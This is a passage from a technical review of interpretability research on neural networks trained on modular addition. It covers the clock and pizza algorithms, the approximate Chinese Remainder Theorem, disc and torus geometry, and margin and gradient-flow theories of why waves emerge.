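| Frequency | Actual error, from trying every input | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The network is thus much closer to the integral than the proof guarantees. Some rectangles cover too much area and others too little, and these errors mostly cancel, but the proof's error bound is calculated as if they all added up. Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to account for the cancellation. The neurons are also unevenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between their preferred directions average about 3.1 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees, close to what random placement would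 produce.

These limits are a weaker kind of guarantee than the one for S5. They apply to the absolute-value half of the ReLU layer, not to the network's final answers, so they do not guarantee any particular accuracy.

The pattern seems to be common. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron not dominated by a constant term had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 neurons. The 100 consistent networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and for 82% of these, all the measured errors were below 10%. The median guaranteed limit in those cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive calculation.

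So far, researchers have had to write each such proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to break the activity of several layers into recurring features. On small language models, the method gave useful limits for individual layers, but the errors were too large for a useful guarantee about the whole network.

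### Whether an explanation is the only one

Even when a description is guaranteed to be highly accurate, other good descriptions may exist. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues investigated whether explanations are unique, using networks small enough for them to list every candidate. The networks had learned Boolean functions, which turn inputs of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1.

The team followed two common research strategies. One is to find a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour and then work out what that part computes. The other is to start with a possible algorithm and look for its intermediate results inside the network. Neither led to a unique explanation. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), one network could contain several error-free circuits, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network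 under causal tests.

The second strategy has a more general weakness. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the functions linking them can be arbitrarily complex. A match is informative only if the researcher restricts those functions, for example to weighted sums.

Later studies have looked at when rival circuits arise. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* trained more small networks on Boolean tasks. Wider layers led to many more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks also made circuits more redundant. Training methods that favour sparse weights were only weakly linked to having a unique circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested language models from three families and found that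 alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour.

Rival circuits may implement the same algorithm, since a network can contain several copies of one method. The evidence is mixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation, but the circuits in its own experiments were not interchangeable.

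The worry is less serious for the named algorithms than these results might suggest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Chughtai and colleagues' finding that networks learn different representations from different random starts as further evidence of non-uniqueness, but each of those networks could still have a single correct explanation. The dispute about S5 did concern the same kind of network, and the two rival accounts turned out to describe two properties of the same neurons.

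Proofs of accuracy are also a stricter test than reproducing a network's behaviour. A circuit that gives the right answers passes the usual tests even if the rest of the network does something else. The ρ-set verifier compares the ideal weights with all of the real ones, and every difference lowers the guarantee. It also doesn't need the flexible matching that Sutter and colleagues criticise, because the description already specifies the weights. Explanations can therefore be ranked by how much accuracy they guarantee and how quickly the guarantee can be computed, and by that measure the ρ-set account is clearly ahead of the coset account. A shorter description of the same networks, or one that also covers the other 45, could still do better.

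## Surveys of many networks: whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

A proof of accuracy tests an explanation on one network at a time. Two 2025 studies, by largely the same team, instead measured many networks trained on modular addition to find what they had in common. McCracken and colleagues concluded that all of them use one general method, which they named the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, and that the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not arise in practice.

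### From remainders to approximate cosets

Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so the number is 10. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, every such pair of remainders corresponds to exactly one number from 0 to 90, because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1.

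The Chinese remainder theorem turns one large addition into two small ones. To add 50 and 51 mod 91, for example, we can add their remainders after division by 7 and by 13. The remainders after division by 7 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The remainders after division by 13 are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 after subtracting 13. The answer is 10, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

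Each list is a coset, and a neuron can detect cosets if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. On 66 points, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at every multiple of 6. McCracken and colleagues expected networks trained on composite moduli to use such frequencies. Early results looked promising, but many networks had only one such frequency, and their other frequencies gave no exact cosets. The neurons seemed to behave the same way whether or not their frequency gave exact cosets.

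The team therefore loosened the definition. On 67 points, a wave of frequency 11 never repeats, since 67 is prime, but steps of 6 still change it very little. If the wave is 1 at 0, it is 0.996 at 6, 0.982 at 12 and 0.961 at 18. These numbers are neighbours on the circle for frequency 11, and a run of such neighbours is an approximate coset. In general, the step d is the number for which f × d leaves remainder 1 after division by n, where f is the frequency and n the modulus. (For 11 and 67 it is 61, which is the same as going back 6.) An approximate coset around c is then

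{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of steps in each direction. Reading a neuron's values in the order 0, d, 2d and so on also turns a wave of frequency f into a wave of frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues call this remapping, and it lets them compare neurons of different frequencies directly.

They describe each neuron by a formula that they call the simple neuron model. With w = 2πf/n, its preactivation is

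cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − ψ)

and its contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to cos(wc − φ − ψ). The angles φ and ψ are its phases, the positions on the circle where its two waves peak. The neuron responds most strongly when a is near φ and b is near ψ, and then it favours answers near φ + ψ.

Together, the neurons of one frequency favour an approximate coset around the right answer. Several frequencies narrow the choice to one number, much as two remainders do in the exact theorem. In Nanda and colleagues' network for addition mod 113, for example, an answer that is off by eight is only one step from the right one on the circle for frequency 14, but almost opposite it on the circle for frequency 35.

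This is the constructive interference that Nanda and colleagues had already found, described as an intersection of sets. McCracken and colleagues add the claim that this description fits every network. They accept that the pizza and the clock can compute their waves differently. They compare the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the pending items in a queue or a linked list.

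### How many frequencies a network needs

An exact decomposition of n needs no more than about log n parts, because n cannot have more prime factors than that. McCracken and colleagues derived a similar figure for approximate cosets. They assumed that a network picks m frequencies at random and gives answer c the sum of the waves cos(w(a+b−c)). With probability at least ρ, the right answer then leads every other answer by more than δm, provided that

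m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

If ρ is one half and δ is about 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n. For n = 113, ln n is about 4.7, so five random frequencies should have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of 0.78. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, which give a lead of 2.41 when weighted equally. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the paper's appendix calls the result a heuristic.

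To test the prediction, the team counted the frequencies in networks without attention and in Zhong and colleagues' two types of transformer. The moduli ranged from 3 to 4,999 for the networks without attention and from 7 to 4,013 for the transformers, and included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. A logarithmic curve fitted the counts very well in all three architectures.

The fitted curve shows the combined effect of the modulus and the training settings, which the researchers had to change as the modulus grew. For the networks without attention, they lowered the weight decay from 0.005 to 0.0000005 and the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001, and they gave each network 8n neurons. Their experiments show that width and other settings also affect the number of frequencies, in ways they say they don't fully understand.

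The formula also gives a sufficient number of frequencies, which may differ from the number a network learns in training. Networks with a single hidden layer and no embedding table learn all the available frequencies, about n/2. Adding an embedding table or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues were the first to show how to cause this change, but they do not know why it happens.

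Later results suggest that the training method also affects how many frequencies a network needs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tested networks with two hidden layers on addition mod 31, where 15 frequencies are available and ln n is about 3.4. With the usual training method, the networks needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy. With deep feedback control, a different way of working out how each weight should change, they needed 9.3. Both results are consistent with logarithmic growth, because the formula allows any constant multiple of ln n. For the same reason, the prediction is hard to refute by testing a single modulus.

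The prediction follows from assuming that networks add up waves, whether or not anyone calls the result an intersection of cosets. The resemblance to the exact theorem is also superficial, because networks use several frequencies both for 91, which has only two prime factors, and for 59, which is prime.

### How loose the description is

An approximate coset can be very large. The wave of frequency 11 on 67 points is positive at 33 of them, and the formal definition even allows a run that covers every number. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets. But they acknowledge in an appendix that any neuron made of waves satisfies the theorem, so it can't show that networks use cosets. Whether the account is right depends on how well the neuron formula fits, which is why most of the team's experiments test that fit.

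One of its illustrations is weak evidence. It plots the preactivations of three neurons, including one from Zhong and colleagues' pizza network and one from their clock network, and they look almost identical after remapping. But the plots fix b at 5 and vary only a. With b fixed, cos(w(a+b)) is also a plain wave in a, so a neuron that received the clock's angle sum would look much the same.

The large-scale fits are stronger, because they cover both inputs. For each combination of learning rate and weight decay in a large grid, the researchers trained ten networks and replaced their neurons with fitted waves. For a large share of the combinations, all ten networks still answered everything correctly. In networks without attention, sums of a wave in a and a wave in b were enough even with four layers. In transformers, the layers after the first also needed waves in a + b.

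Nanda and colleagues had used a nine-term formula with products of waves. The two formulas may be compatible, because theirs described a neuron's output, and applying a ReLU to the sum of two waves produces such products.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that replacing a network's weights with ideal waves can preserve accuracy even if the waves have the wrong shape, which limits what such replacement tests can show. He trained networks with a single hidden layer on addition mod 97, using 15 random starts. The input weights of most neurons were near-perfect square waves, which jump between one high value and one low value, rather than cosines. Yet replacing the weights with ideal cosines gave 99.96% accuracy, compared with 99.92% for ideal square waves and 99.98% for the original networks.

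Replacing a network's weights with ideal waves can even give it an ability it lacked. Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30% of the answers were wrong, and they got only 0.40% of the pairs held out of training right. When he rebuilt the weights as ideal waves, using each neuron's main frequency and phases, accuracy rose to 95.8%. The original weights contained enough information for a working algorithm, but the networks were not carrying it out successfully.

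Square waves fit the idea of approximate cosets rather well. A neuron with square-wave inputs treats all the numbers in one half of the circle alike, and if it has no offset, it fires only when both a and b are in their preferred halves. The simple neuron formula is stricter and fits less well, since a single cosine accounts for only about 81% of the variation in an ideal square wave.

McCracken and colleagues also count opposite findings as support for their theory. In 5,000 networks trained on addition mod 66, frequencies that give exact cosets appeared more often than others, and they call this strong evidence that networks try to imitate the exact theorem. In 100,000 networks trained on addition mod 91, every frequency appeared about equally often, as it did for the prime 89, and they call this strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Since they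 count either result as support, neither is much evidence for the theory.

Frequencies that are simple multiples of one another separate the answers less well, so a network that intersects approximate cosets should avoid combining them. In the mod 91 networks, frequencies 1 and 4 were less common when frequency 2 was present. But this is at most a tendency, because the accompanying pizzas in Zhong and colleagues' Model A have exactly twice the frequency of the main ones.

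By comparison, the networks in *Prime Fourier Embeddings* (2026) use the exact theorem. They received ready-made waves for the primes from 3 to 23 and learned addition for moduli such as 15 and 385. Removing the waves for a prime that divides the modulus lowered accuracy by 29 to 88 percentage points, while removing those for any other prime made no detectable difference in 77% of the configurations. The exact theorem thus predicts which parts of a network matter before anyone examines it, whereas the approximate version allows almost any set of frequencies.

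The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem would not describe a network whose important neurons mixed many unrelated frequencies. The team found partial exceptions in about a quarter of the mod 91 runs, which contained neurons that each combine several related frequencies. The team calls these fine-tuning neurons. Deleting a whole group of them hardly changed the accuracy of the network it examined most closely.

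*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that one ReLU neuron, trained alone without weight decay, does not always settle on a single frequency. Because one neuron can't solve modular addition, this result is a reason for caution about general theories but not evidence against the surveys.

### The disc and the torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the same neuron formula to study the shape that the preactivations form. They took all the first-layer neurons of one frequency and treated their preactivations for each pair (a, b) as the coordinates of a point. With hundreds of neurons, these points could in principle span hundreds of dimensions.

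They proved that the points need only two or four dimensions, depending on the phases. If both phases of every neuron are equal, so that φ = ψ, the angle-sum identities give

cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ + (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The bracketed terms are the same for every neuron and equal twice the coordinates of the midpoint between a and b on the circle, so the points fill a disc, the inside of the pizza's circle. If the phases differ, each preactivation is a weighted sum of four quantities: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These record the positions of a and b separately, so the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where two angles also specify every point, one around the ring and one around the tube.

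The difference between the phases also explains the scores that such networks produce. The simple neuron's preactivation equals

2 cos((w(a+b) − φ − ψ)/2) · cos((w(a−b) − φ + ψ)/2)

With equal phases, the second cosine is cos(w(a−b)/2) for every neuron, so the sum over many neurons keeps that factor and gives the pizza's score. With independent phases, the second cosine varies from neuron to neuron, and the average of its absolute value does not depend on a − b. The total is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), the clock's score. Swaroop calculated that each neuron of this kind adds an average of about 0.135 to the right answer's score, whatever the inputs.

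A network can therefore produce the clock's scores without multiplying anything before its ReLUs, which explains why Zhong and colleagues saw clock-like scores in networks with side-by-side embeddings and no attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained such networks and found a torus, a possibility they say nobody had identified before. The scores Zhong and colleagues measured did not match the clock's exactly, probably because a real network has a limited number of neurons with unevenly spread phases. McCracken and colleagues found an even spread only about half the time.

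### Zhong's own networks, examined again

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded Models A and B, the pizza and the clock that Zhong and colleagues had published. They applied principal component analysis to the first-layer preactivations of one frequency from each, and did the same for two new networks without attention:

| Network | Frequency | Variance in the largest components | Shape |
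|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (constant attention) | 17 | over 99% in two | disc |
| Model B (ordinary attention) | 21 | over 99% in two | disc |
| Embeddings added | 27 | over 99% in two | disc |
| Embeddings side by side | 22 | about 25% in each of four | torus |

The disc in Model B was surprising because Model B was the standard example of a clock. If its attention layer had added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would have landed at one point on the rim. The neurons' outputs also looked like the pizza's. In both Model A and Model B, neurons of the chosen frequency responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, and more weakly as the distance grew.

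To see whether this was typical, the researchers trained four types of network with one hidden layer. They trained 703 networks in total according to the main text, but 703 of each type according to an appendix. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that it responded to most strongly. In a neuron with equal phases, those two inputs are the same number. The networks that added their embeddings followed this rule almost perfectly, both types of transformer followed it with some spread, and the networks with side-by-side embeddings did not.

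They compared the types with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero if two distributions are identical. The table shows how far the networks with ordinary attention, the supposed clocks, were from each of the others:

| Compared with | Inputs with the strongest response | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.034 | 0.208 | 0.775 |
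| Embeddings added | 0.124 | 0.708 | 0.969 |
| Embeddings side by side | 0.172 | 1.099 | 1.236 |

On every measure, the supposed pizzas were the networks closest to the supposed clocks, and the two are nearly the same in where their neurons respond. But all the differences were statistically significant, and the gap in gradient symmetricity is large. An appendix to the paper calls this gap a "very strong difference" but still concludes that the two types of transformer are very close under all metrics, which the table does not support.

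Another test counted the holes in each shape. A disc has none, a circle encloses one, and a torus has two independent loops around a hollow interior. The team measured the shapes in 100 networks of each type with one, two and three layers. In the first layer, the transformers and the networks that added their embeddings mostly had discs, while the side-by-side networks had tori. Later layers usually had a disc or a circle. The method tends to miss small holes, so some of the apparent discs in the logits were rings. Many other shapes also have no holes, so this test is weaker evidence for the pizza's disc than the principal components are.

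### Whether any network uses the clock

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is theoretically possible but "does not occur naturally in practice". Whether they are right depends on what counts as a clock. They mean a network whose attention layer already produces cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), so that the layer's output lies on a circle. Zhong and colleagues did describe the clock as relying on attention to multiply, and the disc is strong evidence that Model B is not a clock in that sense.

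A disc or a torus before the ReLU is not evidence against the original analysis. Nanda and colleagues found that attention and the neurons shared the multiplication, and they measured cos(w(a+b)) in the neurons' combined outputs, after the ReLU.

The disc also leaves some of Model B's behaviour unexplained. Adding the two embeddings would not by itself give Model B low gradient symmetricity, or make its accuracy independent of a − b when only one circle is left. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues offer a partial explanation in an appendix. In networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons combine the simple formula with a wave in a + b, so attention does some multiplication, but not enough to replace the pizza's disc.

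The same team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, makes a milder claim in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a 2025 workshop abstract. They say that both types of transformer contain pizza neurons in the first layer and clock interactions in later layers and the logits. This fits the evidence better than the claim that clocks never occur. It also helps explain the gradual change that Zhong and colleagues saw as they increased the attention rate. If attention lets a network move its phases apart and do some multiplication, networks can score anywhere between the pizza and the clock.

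The clock and the pizza are one algorithm in the sense that both can start from the same kind of neuron and add up waves of several frequencies. But they differ in whether the scores depend on a − b, and this affects which pairs a network is likely to get wrong. The disc and torus result is more informative than the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem because it connects that difference to the phases, which can be measured.

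Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and work from 2026 has not settled on one view. Memana still describes the clock and the pizza as qualitatively different mechanisms. *Grokking Can Be Steered* treats the pizza as a separate algorithm and reports that none of its networks used it. The networks' distance irrelevance was always above 0.97, compared with 0.17 for Model A. The study also shows that variance explained can't settle the question alone, because waves of the clock's form explained 81% of the variance in artificial scores generated by the pizza formula.

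The networks in that study received their two inputs side by side, so a torus would explain the lack of pizzas, although nobody tested for one. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* provides more direct support for this explanation. In a network with 1,024 neurons trained on addition mod 15, each neuron had a single frequency, and its two input phases were independent and evenly spread around the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' theorem gives a torus under that condition.

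### The networks without circular embeddings

Neither survey settles what happens in the networks that failed Zhong and colleagues' test for circular embeddings, as about two-thirds of the one-layer networks did. McCracken and colleagues demonstrated their explanation of the looping curves on only one network.

Their large-scale fits provide better, though indirect, evidence. The team did not select networks for circular embeddings, yet in a large share of the settings, replacing neurons with waves did not ruin the networks' accuracy. It should often have done so if most one-layer networks used some unknown method. The non-circular networks therefore probably use the same waves as the others, in embeddings that principal component analysis fails to separate. Confirming this would require measuring circularity and fitting the neuron formula in the same networks, which neither survey reports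 doing.

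## Mathematical theory: why training produces waves and representations

The surveys found the same kind of neuron in thousands of trained networks: one that adds a wave in a to a wave in b. Since 2023, several teams have tried to derive this pattern from the task and the training method. If such a derivation works, someone could in principle have predicted the networks' methods before anyone looked inside a network.

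### A network written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for weights that solve modular addition. The network has one layer of neurons, with no embedding table and no attention. Each neuron squares its preactivation instead of applying a ReLU, which makes the algebra exact. For a neuron of frequency k, with w = 2πk/p as before, the preactivation is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

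and the neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). The phases φ and ψ are random, but the output phase must be their sum.

Write A for wa + φ and B for wb + ψ. The square of the preactivation is

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The output weight multiplies each of these five terms. By the identity 2 cos x cos y = cos(x − y) + cos(x + y), every product of two cosines splits into two waves:

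| Term of the square | After multiplying by cos(wc + φ + ψ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | cos(wc + φ + ψ) |
| ½ cos 2A | ¼ cos(w(2a−c) + φ − ψ) + ¼ cos(w(2a+c) + 3φ + ψ) |
| ½ cos 2B | ¼ cos(w(2b−c) − φ + ψ) + ¼ cos(w(2b+c) + φ + 3ψ) |
| cos(A + B) | ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½ cos(w(a+b+c) + 2φ + 2ψ) |
| cos(A − B) | ½ cos(w(a−b−c) − 2ψ) + ½ cos(w(a−b+c) + 2φ) |

Only one of these nine waves, ½ cos(w(a+b−c)), contains neither φ nor ψ. The other eight average to zero over many neurons of the same frequency whose phases are independent and evenly spread around the circle, because they are positive as often as they are negative. The remaining wave is half the clock's score.

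Gromov's formula uses every frequency. For p = 113, the 56 cosines add up to 56 for the right answer and to −½ for every wrong one, so the right answer stands out far more clearly than with five frequencies.

With finitely many neurons, the unwanted waves don't cancel completely, so the formula becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. Gromov also trained such networks and compared them with the formula. Their weights were close to periodic, and the output phase was close to φ + ψ in most neurons. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula, because training can adjust the phases, while the formula uses random ones.

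The same algebra produces the pizza's weakness. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the phases also drop out of the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c, and the three surviving waves add up to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the pizza algorithm's score with its distance factor squared. He and colleagues worked out that when such a network uses all frequencies equally, its scores have false peaks at 2a and 2b as well as the true peak at a + b. For 3 + 5 (mod 23), the right answer 8 scores 5.25, the answers 6 and 10 score 2.375, and all the others score −0.5. The false peaks are always halfway between the lowest score and the true peak, so the network still gets the answer right.

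Real networks mostly use ReLUs, but the difference matters less than one might expect. He et al. trained a ReLU network on addition mod 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential. It fell to about 4%, which is chance, with the cube or with no nonlinearity at all. The functions that work all have an even part, which takes the same value at t and −t. The ReLU's even part is |t|/2, which is also the part that a ρ-set circuit relies on.

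### Why a large margin favours single waves

Gromov's formula shows that waves can solve the task, but other weights can solve it too. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why training produces waves instead of these alternatives. They describe one alternative, a network of squared neurons that simply stores the table. It uses two neurons for each pair of inputs, or 25,538 for p = 113, and its weights are not sparse in frequency.

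Their answer relies on the margin, which for each pair of inputs is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. A network's margin is the smallest of these differences over all pairs of inputs. Doubling every weight in a network whose neurons square their inputs multiplies all its scores by eight, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose weights have the same total size. By an earlier theorem, if training minimises the usual loss plus a very small penalty on the size of the weights, the best possible network has nearly the largest margin possible for weights of that total size.

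Each neuron has three lists of weights, one for a, one for b and one for the answer. Let uₖ, vₖ and rₖ be the strengths of frequency k in the three lists. If the phases fit together, the neuron's average contribution to the right answer's lead is proportional to

u₁v₁r₁ + u₂v₂r₂ + u₃v₃r₃ + …

with one product for each frequency. The size limit caps the sum of the squares of all the strengths.

Suppose each list has a total squared strength of 1. A neuron with a single frequency has strengths 1, 1 and 1, so it contributes their product, 1. If a neuron splits its weights equally between two frequencies, its strengths are all 0.707, so each frequency contributes 0.354 and the total is 0.707. With n equal frequencies, the total falls to 1/√n. A neuron therefore uses its weights most efficiently when it concentrates on one frequency. Its contribution is largest when the output phase equals the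 sum of the input phases, which is the condition in Gromov's formula.

The network as a whole needs every frequency to maximize the margin. On any one circle, the scores of all the answers add up to zero, so the average score of the wrong answers is the same whichever frequencies the network uses. The margin depends on the highest wrong score, which is lowest when all the wrong answers tie. They tie only if all frequencies count equally.

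Morwani and colleagues prove that, for prime p and at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113), every network with the largest margin consists of single-frequency neurons and uses each frequency at least once. They also trained networks of 500 neurons on addition mod 71. With neurons that square their input and the theorem's penalty, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, the margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost all of each neuron's strength was in one frequency. With ReLUs and ordinary weight decay, which adds up squares instead of cubes, the strongest frequency typically held about 90% of a neuron's squared strength.

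The argument extends to other groups, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. Under a condition on the characters that holds for S5, each neuron in a largest-margin network corresponds to a single representation, and every representation except the trivial one appears. For S5, the theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons. Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 2,000, and each neuron came to correspond to a single representation.

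Chughtai and colleagues' S5 networks, which had only 128 neurons, usually learned two representations and never the 6-dimensional one. The margin theorem correctly describes the individual neurons in these networks but not the set of representations they used. The same is true for Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used five of 56 frequencies.

### What training does to a single neuron

A margin theorem identifies the best network, but training might never reach it. Two papers from 2026 study the path training takes. They use gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, so the weights move along a smooth curve.

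*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* extends earlier work on modular addition, by a smaller version of the same team, to all finite groups. Its main theorem concerns networks of squared neurons with random starting weights. With probability 1, each neuron converges to a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different, and its weights for all the others shrink to zero. The three matrices that describe the neuron's remaining weights have rank one, and each is proportional to a product of the other two or of their conjugate transposes. For modular addition, each neuron therefore ends up with one frequency and an output phase equal to the sum of its input phases.

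The proof starts early in training, when the scores are small and all answers are about equally probable. During this period, the neurons hardly affect one another. Each one increases a quantity that, for modular addition, is the same sum of triple products that appears in the margin argument. Mixtures of several representations can be resting points, but only unstable ones, and random starting weights lead to them with probability zero.

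The same equations explain how one frequency comes to dominate a neuron. Each of a frequency's three strengths grows at a rate that depends on the product of the other two. If the phases fit and the three strengths are equal, a frequency that starts twice as strong as another grows four times as fast. The random starting weights give each frequency a strength and a phase error, and the frequency with the greatest strength and the smallest error usually dominates, which He and colleagues call a lottery ticket mechanism.

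These assumptions are some way from the networks that researchers dissected:

| | Gradient-flow proof | Nanda and colleagues' transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | square | ReLU |
| Input weights | separate for each neuron | shared embedding and attention |
| Share of the table used in training | 100% | 30% |
| Size of the weights | fixed, then only a scale factor grows | free, with weight decay |
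| Steps | infinitely small | finite |

The proof also replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate while the scores are small. The team shows that the training paths under the real and approximate losses stay close for any fixed length of time, if the initial scale is small enough. But the theorem describes the limit as training time goes to infinity, so strictly it applies only to the approximate loss.

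The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the network gets the answers right. In a second stage of training, the neurons' weights keep their directions and only their scale grows. The loss then falls towards zero if the right answer already has the highest score. The team proves that this condition holds for commutative groups with an odd number of elements, such as addition mod 113. For non-commutative groups, the team relies on experiments, including one on a group of 21 elements.

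Grokking also cannot occur when a network trains on the whole table, because no pairs are left to generalise to. He and colleagues therefore studied it in experiments that trained a network on 75% of the table for addition mod 23. The network first learned pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, while its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero. It then memorised those too. During memorisation, all the frequencies in a neuron grew at different speeds, and weight decay later removed all but the strongest. This fits the lottery account, but no one has yet proved it for training on part of the table.

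### Why the numbers form a circle

Late in training, networks that sort inputs into K equally common classes often arrange their output weights so that every class is equally far from every other, a pattern called neural collapse. This pattern takes K − 1 dimensions, so the theory of neural collapse seems to predict 96 for addition mod 97. Networks trained on modular addition instead put the numbers on a circle, which takes only two dimensions, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) sets out to explain why.

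They compare placing the classes on a circle with spreading them over 96 dimensions. Spreading them out lowers the loss by an amount that stays bounded as K grows, but the extra penalty from weight decay, or from similar terms that penalize the number of dimensions, grows in proportion to K. The circle is therefore favored once the penalty's strength exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/K, so less weight decay is needed when there are more classes.

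Tan and colleagues also explain why the embeddings come to lie in the same plane as the output weights. The output weights settle into this plane first. The training signal that reaches the embeddings then lies in that plane, and weight decay shrinks any part of the embeddings outside it. Within the plane, evenly spaced points minimise the loss.

The analysis starts from the plane because the team observed it in trained networks, and this assumption is its weak point. Nanda and colleagues' output map had ten dimensions, two for each of five frequencies. The theory therefore explains why each frequency gives an evenly spaced circle more convincingly than it explains why a network has a particular number of circles.

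### The same structure without a neural network

All these proofs assume neurons. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested whether the result depends on them by using a kernel machine, which predicts by measuring how similar a new input is to each training example. An exact formula gives its weights, so it needs no gradual training. Ordinary kernel machines cannot learn which features of the input matter, so the team added a way to do this and repeated three steps:

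1. Fit the kernel machine to the training pairs exactly.
2. Measure how strongly its outputs respond to small changes in each input number, and collect the results in a matrix.
3. Use that matrix to transform the inputs, so that the directions that mattered count for more in the next round.

On addition mod 61, the machine's training loss was zero in every round. Its accuracy on the hidden pairs was close to zero for about the first eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. So it grokked even though it had no neurons and its training loss never changed.

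In the part of the learned matrix that links the symbols for a to the symbols for b, each row was a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. Such matrices, called circulant, are closely related to waves because the discrete Fourier transform reduces each one to a single number per frequency. For multiplication, the same pattern appeared once the researchers relabeled the numbers so that multiplication became addition. Neural networks trained on the same tasks also had this pattern.

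Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices carries out Fourier multiplication, the algorithm later called the clock. The proof uses the full table and a separate matrix for each possible answer. The machine in the experiments had one matrix for all the answers and was trained on only part of the table, so the proof shows that circulant features can support the clock but not that the trained machine used it.

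In the most informative experiment, the researchers skipped feature learning. They filled a circulant matrix with random numbers and used it to transform the inputs of an ordinary kernel machine, which then generalised better than the machine that learned its own matrix. The transformation also helped neural networks. When trained on 17.5% of the table, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% accuracy on the hidden pairs within several hundred epochs, whereas networks with ordinary inputs had not done so after 3,000.

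A learner needs features that respect the symmetry of the task, in which adding 1 to a has the same effect on the answer as adding 1 to b. It doesn't have to pick out a few frequencies, since a random circulant matrix generally contains all of them. I think this is good evidence that the waves come largely from the task.

 The small handful of frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer would then owe more to the network and its training.

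The evidence is limited because a kernel machine is still built from weighted sums and products, and it received the numbers as the same unordered symbols. A learner given decimal digits might well find a method closer to the one taught in school.

### What the theory predicted and what it leaves to chance

None of this work predicted the clock. Gromov cites Nanda's 2022 write-up, and Morwani and colleagues set out to explain findings that Nanda, Chughtai and their colleagues had already published. The mathematics was already available, since Gromov's derivation needs only school trigonometry and the representation theory behind the group results is much older than the networks. The obstacle to predicting the clock was probably that few people had thought to ask the question.

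The theory has done better at predicting new cases. Gromov's formula also covers tasks such as a² + b² if a² and b² replace a and b in the input weights. Networks trained on these tasks learned similar weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports the same kind of match for two more tasks.

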